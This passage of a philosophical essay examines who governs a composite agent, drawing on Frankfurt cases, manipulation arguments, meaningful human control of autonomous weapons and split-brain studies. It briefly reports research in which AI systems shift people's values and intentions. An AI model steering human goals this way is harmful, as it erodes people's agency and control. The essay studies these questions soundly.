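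It is harder to say how responsive a mechanism has to be. If it had to produce a different action whenever there was good enough reason for one, weak-willed people would never be responsible for anything they knew to be wrong. If one possible reason were enough, a shoplifter who would refrain from stealing for a single bizarre reason, and for no other, would pass. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains how this "problem of strange patterns" led Fischer and Ravizza to a compromise, moderate reasons-responsiveness. It has two parts:

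- Receptivity: the mechanism recognises reasons in a regular, understandable pattern.
- Reactivity: it would produce a different action in response to at least some of those reasons.

If someone who chooses their own level of brain stimulation would see slightly slurred speech as a reason to lower it, they should also see badly slurred speech as a reason. But they don't have to act on every reason they see. They may know that a lower level would be wiser but not get round to changing it.

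Alfred Mele objected that this standard of reactivity is too weak. He described a man with such severe agoraphobia that he won't go next door for his daughter's wedding, though he would run outside if his house were on fire. Since he would react to one strong reason, the theory seems to make him responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that a fire would set off a different mechanism. That may be true, but then whether he is responsible depends on what counts as a different mechanism.

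### Who governs when nobody uses the veto

In a variant of the running example, the device, like the person, aims for a level of 4. Each morning the person chooses a level, and the device would replace any choice other than 4. The person always chooses 4, so the device never replaces a choice.

Frankfurt's reasoning supports the view that the person governs the level. Without the device, the level would still have been 4, and for the same reasons. The level serves both components' goals, but only the person's goal helped produce it. On this view, the device does not govern the level, just as Black does not perform Jones's action.

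The other view is that the device governs by being ready to intervene. Frankfurt himself says that what Jones does "is not up to him". If the person had wanted 3, the level would have been 4, but if the device's target had been 3, the level would have been 3. By the conflict test, the device therefore has complete control. Philip Pettit makes a similar argument about politics, holding that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still under the master's power. He compares what he calls virtual control to a cowboy who leaves the cattle alone as long as they head in the right direction.

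I think these arguments explain different things. The person's reasons explain why the level was 4 this morning, while the device's readiness explains why it would have been 4 on any morning, whatever the person had wanted. Similarly, a cowboy can be the reason a herd arrives without being the reason a particular cow took a particular step. If governing means control over a range of matters, the second argument is stronger, though it doesn't show that the device produced any of the levels the person chose.

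Many unused vetoes differ from Black's power because other people know about them. In the setter model, the device proposes a lower level because the person would refuse a higher one. Because the veto helps to explain the outcome, Frankfurt's argument doesn't apply. A learner who knows about the dual controls may likewise drive more boldly, or more nervously, than she would alone.

A veto also differs from Black's power because using it would change the outcome, whereas Black would make Jones do the same thing anyway. If the device could only block the person's choice of 4, and the level would then fall to 0, the level of 4 would depend on the device not blocking it. A holder who considers each choice and lets it through may even be guiding its own decision to hold back. The driving instructor does this if he looks at the junction and judges that he can leave the wheel alone. It is hard to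 say the same of a cut-out that never reached its threshold.

### Whether the mechanism is the person, the device or the loop

Black stands outside Jones. An implant that can replace a person's choice may be part of the route by which every choice takes effect, so it is unclear whether "the mechanism" includes it. Suppose the person has to give a talk today, and a level of 3 would make their speech clearer. We can test three candidates, all with the device that would replace any choice other than 4:

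| What counts as the mechanism | What it would produce today | Verdict on the usual choice of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's deliberation | A choice of 3 | The person guides the level |
| The device's rule | A level of 4 | The rule ignores the person's reasons |
| The person and the device together | A level of 4 | Nobody guides the level |

Fischer's faulty car suggests the first answer. The fault lies between the driver's hands and the wheels, so every turn has to pass through it, but Fischer still says that the driver guides the car. For effects outside the body, Fischer and Ravizza's book adds a second step, which is to ask whether the effect would have been different if the person had moved differently, ignoring any back-up that did not actually operate.

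But we then have to decide what counts as a back-up. Imagine two programs for the device. The first reads the person's choice, passes it on if it is 4 and otherwise substitutes 4. The second doesn't read the choice and always sets the level to 4. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the person seems to guide the level with the first program but not with the second. Yet a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, could simplify the first program into the second, because both produce the same level for every possible choice. It would be odd if a change that can't affect the level changed who governs it.

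A defender could accept this. Frankfurt's point is that two histories with the same result and the same lack of alternatives can differ in what produced the result. With the first program, the person's choice passes through the device to the electrodes. But the defender then has to admit that the person could lose guidance control without losing any influence over the levels, and that no one could detect the loss from the levels.

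In other cases, the loop responds to reasons better than either of its parts. Suppose someone with a gambling problem sees good reasons to go home but can't act on them. An implant detects a surge of craving and damps it, and the person then leaves. The implant changes the behaviour without recognising any reasons, so only the person and the implant together meet both of Fischer and Ravizza's requirements, recognising reasons and reacting to them. It seems natural to count the implant as part of the mechanism here, since the person wouldn't have left without it. But if we count the whole loop in this case and only the person in the other, we need a principle for where to draw the boundary that doesn't depend on which answer we want.

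This theory also makes the components hard to compare because Fischer assumes that a responsible agent can recognise moral reasons. An ordinary stimulator can't, so on a strict reading it could never have guidance control, even if it set every level against the person's wishes. To compare it with the person, we would need a weaker requirement, such as responding to whatever is relevant to its own goal.

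### Locating responsiveness in agents or in causes

Some philosophers want to avoid mechanisms altogether. Michael McKenna, in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms* (2013), argues that agents themselves respond to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza looked at mechanisms because Jones's deliberation, considered by itself, would still respond to a reason to do otherwise, even though Black prevents Jones from acting on one. A theory like McKenna's has to explain how Jones as a whole can count as responsive. One answer is that Black's presence doesn't remove the capacity Jones is using, just as packing a glass in foam doesn't make it less fragile.

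With a composite, this moves the problem from where the mechanism's boundary lies to where the agent's boundary lies. If the agent is the person, the device is like the locked door in John Locke's example of a man who chooses to stay in a room, unaware that he couldn't leave. If the agent is the person and the device together, the agent itself can't respond to a reason for choosing 3.

Carolina Sartorio argues instead, in her 2016 book *Causation and Free Will*, that only the actual causes of what we do matter to our freedom. An idle intervener is not one of those causes, so it doesn't affect our freedom. She counts missing reasons as causes, which lets her explain responsiveness without appealing to what people would have done. For example, the person chooses 4 partly because there is no talk to give today. Franklin's (2016) review, also titled *Causation and Free Will*, quotes her definition,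 on which people are sensitive to reasons when they act on the absence of sufficient reasons to refrain, for a wide enough range of such reasons.

Franklin thinks this view of causation creates a problem for Sartorio. Suppose someone switches a train to another track that leads to the same station. Sartorio says the switch affects the route but doesn't cause the arrival. Jones's reasons appear to play the same role as the switch. Black guarantees the action, so Jones's reasons only determine whether it comes about through his own decision or through Black's intervention.

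Sartorio replies that Jones's reasons do make a difference, because their absence would not have caused the choice. Their absence would have caused Black to intervene, and the intervention would have caused the choice, but she denies that a cause of a cause always causes the final effect. In her view, the absence of Jones's reasons would have threatened the choice, and Black would have had to counter the threat. Franklin answers that with Black in place there was never any threat, and that the absence of those reasons would have caused the choice by triggering Black's intervention, much as lighting a fuse destroys a house by setting off a bomb.

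If Franklin is right, the person who chooses 4 while the device is ready only selects the route by which the level reaches 4. Sartorio's theory, which was designed to make the idle device irrelevant, would then imply that because of the device, the person's choice does not cause the level to reach 4. She could avoid this by giving up her claim about the train, but Franklin notes that she uses the same feature of causation to handle other difficult cases.

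### Tracking and tracing in autonomous systems

The boundary problem has practical consequences when software carries out human decisions. Diplomats and campaigners who want "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons need to say what that phrase means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted guidance control to help define it. They draw the boundary so that the machine is part of the mechanism through which people act, and they propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

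The tracking condition replaces reasons-responsiveness. It requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which says that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was accurate, but it only detected snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that worked this way could attack the right targets as long as circumstances stayed the same.

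The tracing condition adapts the requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold them to account for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

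Neither condition requires a person to approve each action or to be able to stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with critics such as Peter Asaro, who insist that someone must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They agree with Asaro that the weapons of their time failed the tracking condition, but they leave open whether future weapons could meet it.

Governments have not agreed on a definition either. The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2025 the draft text before a United Nations group of experts in Geneva called for human judgement and control suited to the context, which does not resolve most of the disagreement. The group is due to report to a treaty conference in November 2026.

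The tracking condition requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules rather than its driver's personal interpretation of them. They also say that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon tracks the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad.

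A stimulator that its manufacturer has locked at 10 could therefore be under meaningful human control without being under the patient's control. The patient could object that the manufacturer's reasons are not the relevant ones. To agree, we would have to decide whose reasons ought to count, which can't tell us whose reasons the stimulator actually follows. To find that out, we can drop the word "relevant" and apply the conflict test to the patient and the manufacturer.

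## Goals that someone else put there

The conflict test uses the components' current goals, so it can mislead if one of them has already changed what the other wants. Suppose the person can set any level they like and their ideal is 4, while the device's ideal is 10. Over time the device moves the person's ideal to 9, and the person now chooses 9. If an observer moved the person's ideal to 5, the level would move to 5, but changing the device's ideal would leave the level the same. By this test the person has complete control, even though the level is only one point from the device's ideal and five points from what the person used to want.

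A device that can change the person's goals doesn't need to disable their veto either. When the device makes the proposals and the default is 0, a person with an ideal of 4 refuses anything above 8. If the device raises the ideal to 5, the same person will accept 10.

Lukes thought that shaping what people want was the most effective use of power. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) raise a similar worry about AI in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. A system that does whatever people intend can also change what they intend, so matching their intentions doesn't guarantee that they stay in control. To apply this to a composite agent, we need a way to tell whether a goal is a person's own. Philosophers have looked for such a test mainly in arguments about free will.

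### Professor Plum in four cases

In 2001 Derk Pereboom attacked the compatibilist view of responsibility with four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Michael McKenna summarises them in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*:

1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him with a technology like radio. They produce his mental states moment by moment, including the reasoning that leads him to kill.
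2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. They can't control him directly, but in his circumstances the program makes the killing inevitable.
3. Plum is an ordinary human being. His home and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing and is exactly as selfish as in the other cases. Determinism is true in his world, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

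In all four cases, Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. He has no irresistible desire, acts in character, and wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He responds to reasons in a stable pattern, and moral reasons usually restrain him when he has little to gain.

Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible in case 1. He then argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next, so Plum is not responsible in case 4 either. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

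- People are not responsible for what others manipulate them into doing in this way.
- There is no difference relevant to responsibility between them and ordinary people in a deterministic world.
- Therefore, ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do.

The second premise could be true of responsibility but false of governing. If the neuroscientists in case 1 want Ms White dead, the killing serves their goal and happens because they have it. In case 4, Plum has no manipulator whose goal the killing could serve. Case 3 is less clear, because a community can raise selfish children without wanting anyone to die. So someone could accept Pereboom's whole argument that nobody is ever to blame and still say that the neuroscientists govern Plum in case 1.

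### Rewriting a person and designing one

Alfred Mele's best-known example, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, is about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because, after long reflection, she values philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth thinks about her new values and fully approves of them, but Mele holds that only Ann's values are autonomous.

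De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe a later pair of his cases. Chuck enjoys killing, and when he was younger he deliberately got rid of his reservations about cruelty. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erases her values overnight and implants Chuck's. She keeps her memories, so her new wish to kill a neighbour surprises her, but it fits her new values and she acts on it. Many people will judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally isn't responsible for hers.

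People who excuse Sally may do so only because they blame the psychologists. To rule this out, philosophers have replaced the psychologists with an electromagnetic storm that has the same effect on a woman called Natalie. If Natalie isn't responsible either, blame for a manipulator can't be the explanation. The two women still differ in who governs them. The new values are equally foreign to both, but Sally's serve whatever purpose the psychologists had, while the storm had no purpose. So a goal can be foreign to someone without belonging to anyone else.

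In Mele's zygote argument, the intervention comes before birth. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, so she creates a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. The first premise is that, because of how Diana made him, Ernie isn't free. The second is that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from someone who grew from an ordinary zygote in the same universe. If both are true, determinism rules out freedom. Diana doesn't overwrite any earlier values, since Ernie didn't exist before she made him.

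Fischer rejects the first claim. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he imagines parents who conceive a child with a specific plan for what the child will do 30 years later, and argues that their plan doesn't affect whether the child is responsible as an adult. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova argues that ordinary people's judgements about such cases don't support the zygote argument. Mele has not taken a side on whether compatibilism is true.

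Even if Fischer is right, Diana passes the conflict test. If she had wanted a different event, she would have made a different zygote, and Ernie would have done something else. Hopeful parents rarely have such influence. The makers of an implant come closer, because they choose its target before it first runs. Like Ernie, the device has no earlier goals to overwrite.

### Hard-line and soft-line replies

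A compatibilist can deny either premise of the manipulation argument. A soft-line reply, such as Demetriou's in *The Soft-line Solution*, accepts that manipulated people aren't responsible but finds a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. Critics like her say that if neuroscientists produce every one of Plum's states, they bypass his agency altogether, and the killing is hardly his action. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) defends a similar reply to case 1. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer treats the cases differently and thinks Plum can be responsible in case 2, where the designers do their work at the start.

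The best objection to soft-line replies is that Pereboom can rewrite the story. In a later version of case 1, the neuroscientists only press a button just before Plum starts to think. Pressing it makes his reasoning more selfish, and that reasoning leads him to kill. Whatever condition a compatibilist adds, someone can describe a manipulator who makes sure the victim meets it. McKenna thinks the only way around this would be a principled reason why nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of an ordinary free action, and he sees no convincing one.

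McKenna (2008), in *A Hard-line Reply to Pereboom's Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, recommends a hard-line reply, which denies that the manipulated person clearly lacks responsibility. He goes through the cases in reverse. Nobody can assume at the outset that Plum is or isn't responsible in case 4, because that is what the argument is about. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, the question should also stay open in case 1.

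Pereboom objects that a clear case can settle an unclear one. An open-minded person who is unsure about case 4 should look for a similar case with a more obvious answer, such as case 1. Only someone who had already decided to remain undecided would extend their doubt about case 4 to case 1.

In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna concedes that case 1 counts against compatibilism, but says that real cases count in its favour. He describes a woman who, as a child, watched a parent go through brutal early chemotherapy, and who came to believe that a life should not be wasted. She didn't choose the experience that shaped her values, yet most people would regard her as free and responsible. Pereboom's view denies that she is, and he admits that this counts against it.

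Her case is good evidence that people can be responsible for acting on values they didn't choose. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate manipulation, because nobody arranged her childhood to produce those values.

### Dr Z and the orphan

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) tested which features of these stories affect people's judgements. He had 240 people read about Bill, who thinks calmly, kills a woman he hates and fully endorses the killing. A scientist, Dr Z, also hates her and plans to raise an orphan who will kill her. Half the participants read that Dr Z carried out the plan on Bill. The other half read that another family adopted Bill first, and that he came to hate the woman by pure chance.

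When Dr Z hadn't raised Bill, 91 per cent of participants agreed that Bill killed the woman of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent when Dr Z had raised him. Participants also rated whether Bill acted on false or missing information and whether the killing reflected who he was deep down. In Sripada's statistical model, these ratings accounted for 82 per cent of the difference between the two groups' judgements of Bill's freedom.

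Sripada then gave another 120 people the version in which Dr Z raised Bill, with an added paragraph in which Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about his victim and was not under an irresistible impulse. This time, 66 per cent agreed that he acted of his own free will. Sripada concludes that people call manipulated agents unfree because they imagine damage to the agents' minds, not because the agents lack ultimate control over where their values came from.

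The second result is strong evidence that many people's judgements depend on what they imagine manipulation does. The statistical model is weaker evidence, because some participants may have decided first that Bill wasn't free and then inferred that the killing didn't reflect his true self. In *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Björnsson notes that other researchers had criticised Sripada's earlier use of this kind of modelling. *What Makes an Intuition a Compatibilist Intuition?* (2013) also challenges Sripada's interpretation of the results.

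Sripada asked about freedom, control and responsibility, but not about whose goal the killing served. Dr Z had already tried his plan on five other children, and each grew up to kill the target Dr Z had chosen. If Dr Z had hated someone else, Bill would presumably have killed that person. One can agree that Bill acted freely and still think that Dr Z governed whom Bill killed.

### Present structure and personal history

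Theories of what makes a goal someone's own fall into two groups. In structural theories, it depends only on how the person's mind is organised at the time. On Frankfurt's theory, people act of their own free will when they want to do something and also want that desire to be the one that moves them. Someone who craves a higher level of stimulation but wishes the craving had no effect on them doesn't meet this condition. The usual objection, as Cyr describes it, is that a recently brainwashed person could meet it. Frankfurt accepts this and says that it doesn't matter how people came to be as they are.

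Gary Watson's 1975 theory replaces the second desire with a judgement of value. On his view, people act freely when what moves them agrees with what they think is worth pursuing. If a device made someone crave level 9 while they still thought 4 was best, they would not be choosing 9 freely, but they would be if the device also changed their judgement.

Historical theories add a condition about how the person came to have the goal. John Christman proposed one in 1991, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes. It says that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

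- they did not resist its development when they attended to that process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it;
- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains the lack of resistance;
- their reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman later changed the first condition. His 2009 version requires that a person would not feel alienated from a value if they reflected on it in light of its history. Being alienated from a value means both feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of one's life. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, finds this ambiguous. If any unease counts as alienation, hardly anyone is autonomous, but if only a deep split in the person counts, almost everyone who still functions meets the condition. Quante thinks the second reading fits Christman's text better but makes the condition too weak.

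Mele's own condition, in *Autonomous Agents*, is that a value is not autonomously someone's own if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their abilities to assess values and to keep or reject them, and they now can't get rid of it. This doesn't apply if they arranged the bypassing themselves, or if other values of theirs support the new one and didn't come from the same kind of interference. By this condition, Beth's new values are not autonomously her own if she can't shed them.

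Fischer and Ravizza apply their ownership condition to the mechanism behind an action, not to particular values. They need the condition because secret brain stimulation could make someone respond well to reasons. A person makes the mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which for Fischer means having certain beliefs. The person must see that their choices affect the world and accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do. They must also base these beliefs on their evidence in an appropriate way, so a manipulator can't satisfy the condition by implanting the beliefs too. Most people acquire these beliefs gradually as they grow up.

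### From 4 to 9 in a year

Suppose the device raises the person's ideal point by 0.1 a week for 50 weeks, starting in January. Each week the person notices that they like a slightly higher level, thinks about it and approves. They don't know that the device is causing the change. By December their ideal point is 9, and they choose that level.

They have approved every step, but they might not have approved the whole change. In January their ideal level was 4, which is closer to 0 than to 9, so they would have preferred no stimulation at all to a level of 9.

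We can compare this with two other ways of reaching 9. In one, the device makes the whole change overnight without asking. In the other, the person requests it in advance, perhaps because a doctor expects the tremor to get worse and they want to be content with a stronger setting. The accounts differ about whether the new ideal is the person's own:

| Account | Small steps, each approved | Overnight, without asking | Requested in advance |
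|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes, at least once the changes stop | Yes | Yes |
| Watson | Yes, if their values changed too | Yes, if their values changed too | Yes, if their values changed too |
| Christman (1991) | Only if they would not have resisted on learning the cause | Only if they would not have resisted on learning the cause | Yes |
| Mele | Depends on whether they could have gone back | No, if they can't shed it | Yes |
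| Fischer and Ravizza | Not before they take responsibility for the device's role | Not before they take responsibility for the device's role | Yes, if they understood what they asked for |

Frankfurt's answers assume that in December the person wants the desire for 9 to move them. His answer for the small steps also needs a qualification, because of his remarks on an imaginary neurologist who controls a subject's mind. In a passage that Sripada quotes, Frankfurt allows that the subject may act freely if the neurologist installs a stable character and then leaves it mostly alone, but he thinks constant interference would make the subject unfree. Weekly adjustments may be frequent enough to count as constant interference, so on his view the person may be less free with the change they approved 50 times than with the one that happened overnight.

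Christman's 1991 condition depends on when we imagine the person learning the cause. In January, someone who saw where the process was heading would resist it. By November, with an ideal above 8, they might be glad of it. Judging each stage by the person's attitude at that stage lets the device influence the standard we judge by, but using the January attitude throughout would mean that nobody could ever outgrow an old preference. His 2009 condition has a similar difficulty, because in December the person may feel uneasy about the device's role and still want to keep the new ideal. Whether they count as autonomous then depends on how much unease amounts to alienation.

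Mele's condition is easier to test. Someone could pause the device in June, tell the person what it has been doing and let them live at lower levels for a while. If they can return to an ideal of 4, the earlier approvals look more like real decisions to keep the new preference. If they can't, or if the device pushes the ideal back up whenever it falls, the approvals count for less.

None of these accounts quite settles who governs, because a person's own goal can still have been chosen for them by another party. To find out, we can apply the conflict test to the process that formed the goal. Suppose the device had aimed to lower the person's ideal instead. If they would have approved 50 small steps down just as readily, the direction came from the device's target and not from their approval. If they would have approved the rises and rejected the falls, perhaps because the rises calmed the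 tremor, their own reasons helped determine where the ideal ended up. In the version with the advance request, a person who had asked for 7 would have got 7, so their January goals govern the December level.

A small influence that always pushes the same way is easy to miss. If unrelated events moved the person's ideal up or down at random by 0.5 points a week, the total change after 50 weeks would typically be about 3.5 points. The device's weekly push is only a fifth as large, but it adds up to 5 points over the same period. Mitelut and colleagues report that in their simulations, AI systems that could affect people's values changed those values drastically even with 10 to 100 times less influence than other sources.

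An advance request doesn't settle what the device should do if the person later objects. Suppose the requested change also happens in small steps, and in June, when their ideal is 6.5, the person asks the device to stop. Continuing would serve the goal they had in January, while stopping would serve the goal they have now, which is partly a result of the January request. Doctors face a related difficulty when a patient's wishes change under stimulation. The person could reduce the problem by saying in January whether a later objection should count, but their January self would still be deciding how much say their June self has.

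## Divided control in split-brain patients and alien hand syndrome

Unlike a person's January and June selves, the two halves of one brain might have different goals while controlling the same body at the same moment. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a tract of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the brain's left and right halves, so that seizures can't easily spread between them. This operation, called a callosotomy, leaves some smaller connections intact. Patients mostly behave as they did before and say they feel unchanged, according to *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about whether the operation divides the mind. The evidence that it does comes mostly from the laboratory.

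### Testing one half at a time

Each half of the brain sees the opposite side of the visual field, and it feels and moves mainly the opposite hand. In most people, only the left half can produce speech. If a researcher flashes a word to the left of where a split-brain patient is looking, too briefly for the eyes to move, only the right half sees it. If the patient then has to name the word aloud, the answer must come from the left half, which didn't see it.

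A patient might fail this test for other reasons, such as poor eyesight, so researchers also run trials in which the same half of the brain takes in the information and gives the answer. A patient who passes those trials and fails only when the other half has to answer probably has a problem with the connection between the halves.

In Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, the neuroscientist Michael Miller says that a patient holding a comb in the left hand with closed eyes can't say what it is, but will run it through their hair if someone asks them to use it. De Haan and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the word "Texas" appeared to the left of where a patient called Joe was looking. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, and his comments showed that he had no idea why.

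Both halves of a split brain can contribute to a drawing without combining what they know. When one half of a patient called JW's brain saw the word "arrow" and the other saw "bow", his left hand drew a bow and arrow, so the halves seemed to have combined the words. But when his right half saw "hot" and his left half saw "dog", his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, rather than a hot dog. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, take this to mean that each half steered the left hand in turn, since each half has some control over the hand on its own side.

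### The interpreter

In a well-known experiment from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a split-brain patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. When he chose matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The shovel matched the snow, which the left hemisphere, the one producing the explanation, had not seen.

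Gazzaniga calls the process behind such answers the interpreter. It works in the left half of the brain and finds reasons for what the person does, including actions that the left half did not start. It doesn't always find a reason, as when Joe could not account for his hat.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, saw what may be the same process in TJ, a woman with a complete callosotomy. Using her right hand, she couldn't arrange four coloured blocks into a square, and after some effort she said something was wrong with her vision. But her vision was fine, since she quickly copied five of six patterns with her left hand. This example is weaker than the shovel because it rests on two attempts with the right hand, and because the left half of her brain was explaining its own failure rather than something the right half had done.

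The shovel example shows that asking people for their reasons is a poor way to find out who governs a composite agent, because the hemisphere that speaks may not be the one that made the choice. The patient's answer was sincere and fitted everything his left hemisphere knew, so neither he nor a listener could have told from the answer alone that it was wrong.

### Two controllers or one

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged the standard account. They tested two patients with complete cuts and confirmed that neither could compare pictures on opposite sides. But the patients could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and they did much better than chance at reporting its position, orientation and identity. Whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech made no difference, even when they were confident of having seen the picture.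 Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

Volz and colleagues replied that two separate controllers could produce the same results. Each half of the brain can direct simple pointing with either hand, and deeper connections may carry rough information about where something is. The halves may also use cross-cueing, in which one half picks up bodily signals produced by the other, such as tiny eye or face movements. Patient LB could name any number from 2 to 9 that only his right half had seen, but he took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out".

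Pinto and colleagues objected that their patients pointed just as quickly when the answer had to cross between the halves, which leaves little time for cueing. Volz and colleagues replied that the patients had had many years to practise, and that the 2017 paper gave no response times for spoken answers, where a delay like LB's would be most revealing. Cueing also works best when there are few possible answers. Someone who can signal "higher" or "lower" can convey a digit but would struggle to convey an unfamiliar face.

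Bekir and colleagues tested new patients, three with complete cuts and a man, BT, who had kept about a centimetre of the tract at the back. In one of the most sensitive tests of whether touch crosses between the halves, an experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. These are the numbers of correct answers:

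| Patient | Corpus callosum | Same hand | Other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TJ | Cut completely | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| NR | Cut completely | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | Cut completely | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ's result is hard to dismiss. Guessing among four fingers would give about seven or eight correct answers in 30, so she did no better than chance. If touch had crossed between her hands even half the time, her chance of scoring so low would have been about 3 in 100,000. LJ's three misses are much weaker evidence, because a patient who succeeded half the time would miss three in a row one time in eight. The researchers stopped some tests early to spare patients frustration, and they counted a score as a failure if it wasn't clearly better than guessing. With so few trials, one answer can change how a patient is classified. NR named three of five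 objects in his left hand and counted as disconnected, while BT named four of five and counted as connected.

Bekir and colleagues conclude that their patients showed no unified control over the hands, and that cross-cueing may explain why Pinto and colleagues' patients seemed to. The two studies overlap less than this suggests. TJ's strongest result concerns touch, while Pinto and colleagues tested vision. The studies directly contradict each other on whether patients can say what they see on the left, but Bekir and colleagues' evidence on this comes from eight trials with two patients, with two correct answers in total. Their patients with complete cuts were also between six months and three years past surgery. Both sets of findings could be right if the halves of the brain start out separate and learn to coordinate over the years.

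### A centimetre of tract

BT passed every test. His surgeon had meant to cut the whole tract but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested. On the usual view, different parts of the tract carry different kinds of information, so the remaining fibres should have let him compare what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt.

Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, measured how closely activity in the two halves of the brain rises and falls together at rest. They scanned six patients and compared them with 100 healthy adults (Petrova, 2025, *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*). In the four patients with complete cuts, most of the usual coordination between the halves was gone. It looked nearly normal in the two with partial cuts, including BT, who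 had lost about 90 per cent of the tract.

So a composite agent's unity need not grow in proportion to the connection between its parts. A small link may be enough to unify them, though the halves of BT's brain had worked together for more than 20 years before the operation and then had about six years to reorganise around the remaining connection. Nobody tested him soon after surgery, so the halves may never have stopped working together.

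Coordinated activity between the hemispheres does not prove that they are communicating. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) showed films to eight patients, six of them with complete cuts. Activity in the two hemispheres became more synchronised across a wide range of brain regions, presumably because both were following the same film.

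### How many minds

Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that split-brain patients undermine the ordinary idea of "a single subject of experience and action". It is odd that they can't put "hot" and "dog" together if they have one mind. But if they have two, it is odd that they get through daily life so smoothly, and it becomes unclear whether everyone else has two minds as well. According to *Split Brains*, Nagel and Derek Parfit concluded that these patients don't have any countable number of minds.

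Elizabeth Schechter accepts that a split-brain patient has two thinkers but holds that the patient is only one person. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, she points out that the left half of the brain uses "I" for whatever either half has done. A patient may say "Why did I do that?" about the left hand, but never says "She did it". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarizes her view as saying that the two experiencing subjects and the one person "need not line up in a simple way". The use of "I" is good evidence about how the left half thinks of itself. It is weaker evidence about the right half, because the right half usually can't speak and a listener could mistake its silence for agreement. If Schechter is right, the question of what a single patient wants may have two answers.

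In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008), Tim Bayne argues that split-brain patients have a single stream of consciousness, which switches between the halves of the brain and is never in both separately. This would explain why patients seldom seem to be in conflict with themselves. The model is harder to reconcile with evidence that both halves can work at once. In a 1994 experiment that Volz and colleagues cite, patients found a target about twice as fast when the researchers divided the display between the two sides, but this did not help people with intact brains. Bayne could reply that the search was unconscious, and de Haan and colleagues agree that unconscious processing is almost certainly divided.

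De Haan and colleagues do not settle how many agents a split-brain patient contains, but suggest testing whether the two halves of the brain make independent choices. Patients would pick one of four options by imagining something, and a scanner would read the choice from each half. Two halves choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time, but habits shared over decades could make them agree more often. If each independently picked the same favourite 70 per cent of the time and each other option 10 per cent, they would agree on 52 per cent of trials. Frequent disagreement would therefore be better evidence for two agents than agreement would be for one.

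None of these views settles whose goals govern the patient. A component doesn't have to be conscious, so a patient with one stream of consciousness could still contain two components. And if a patient contained two conscious thinkers with the same goals, an observer would have no conflict to examine.

### Different information and different goals

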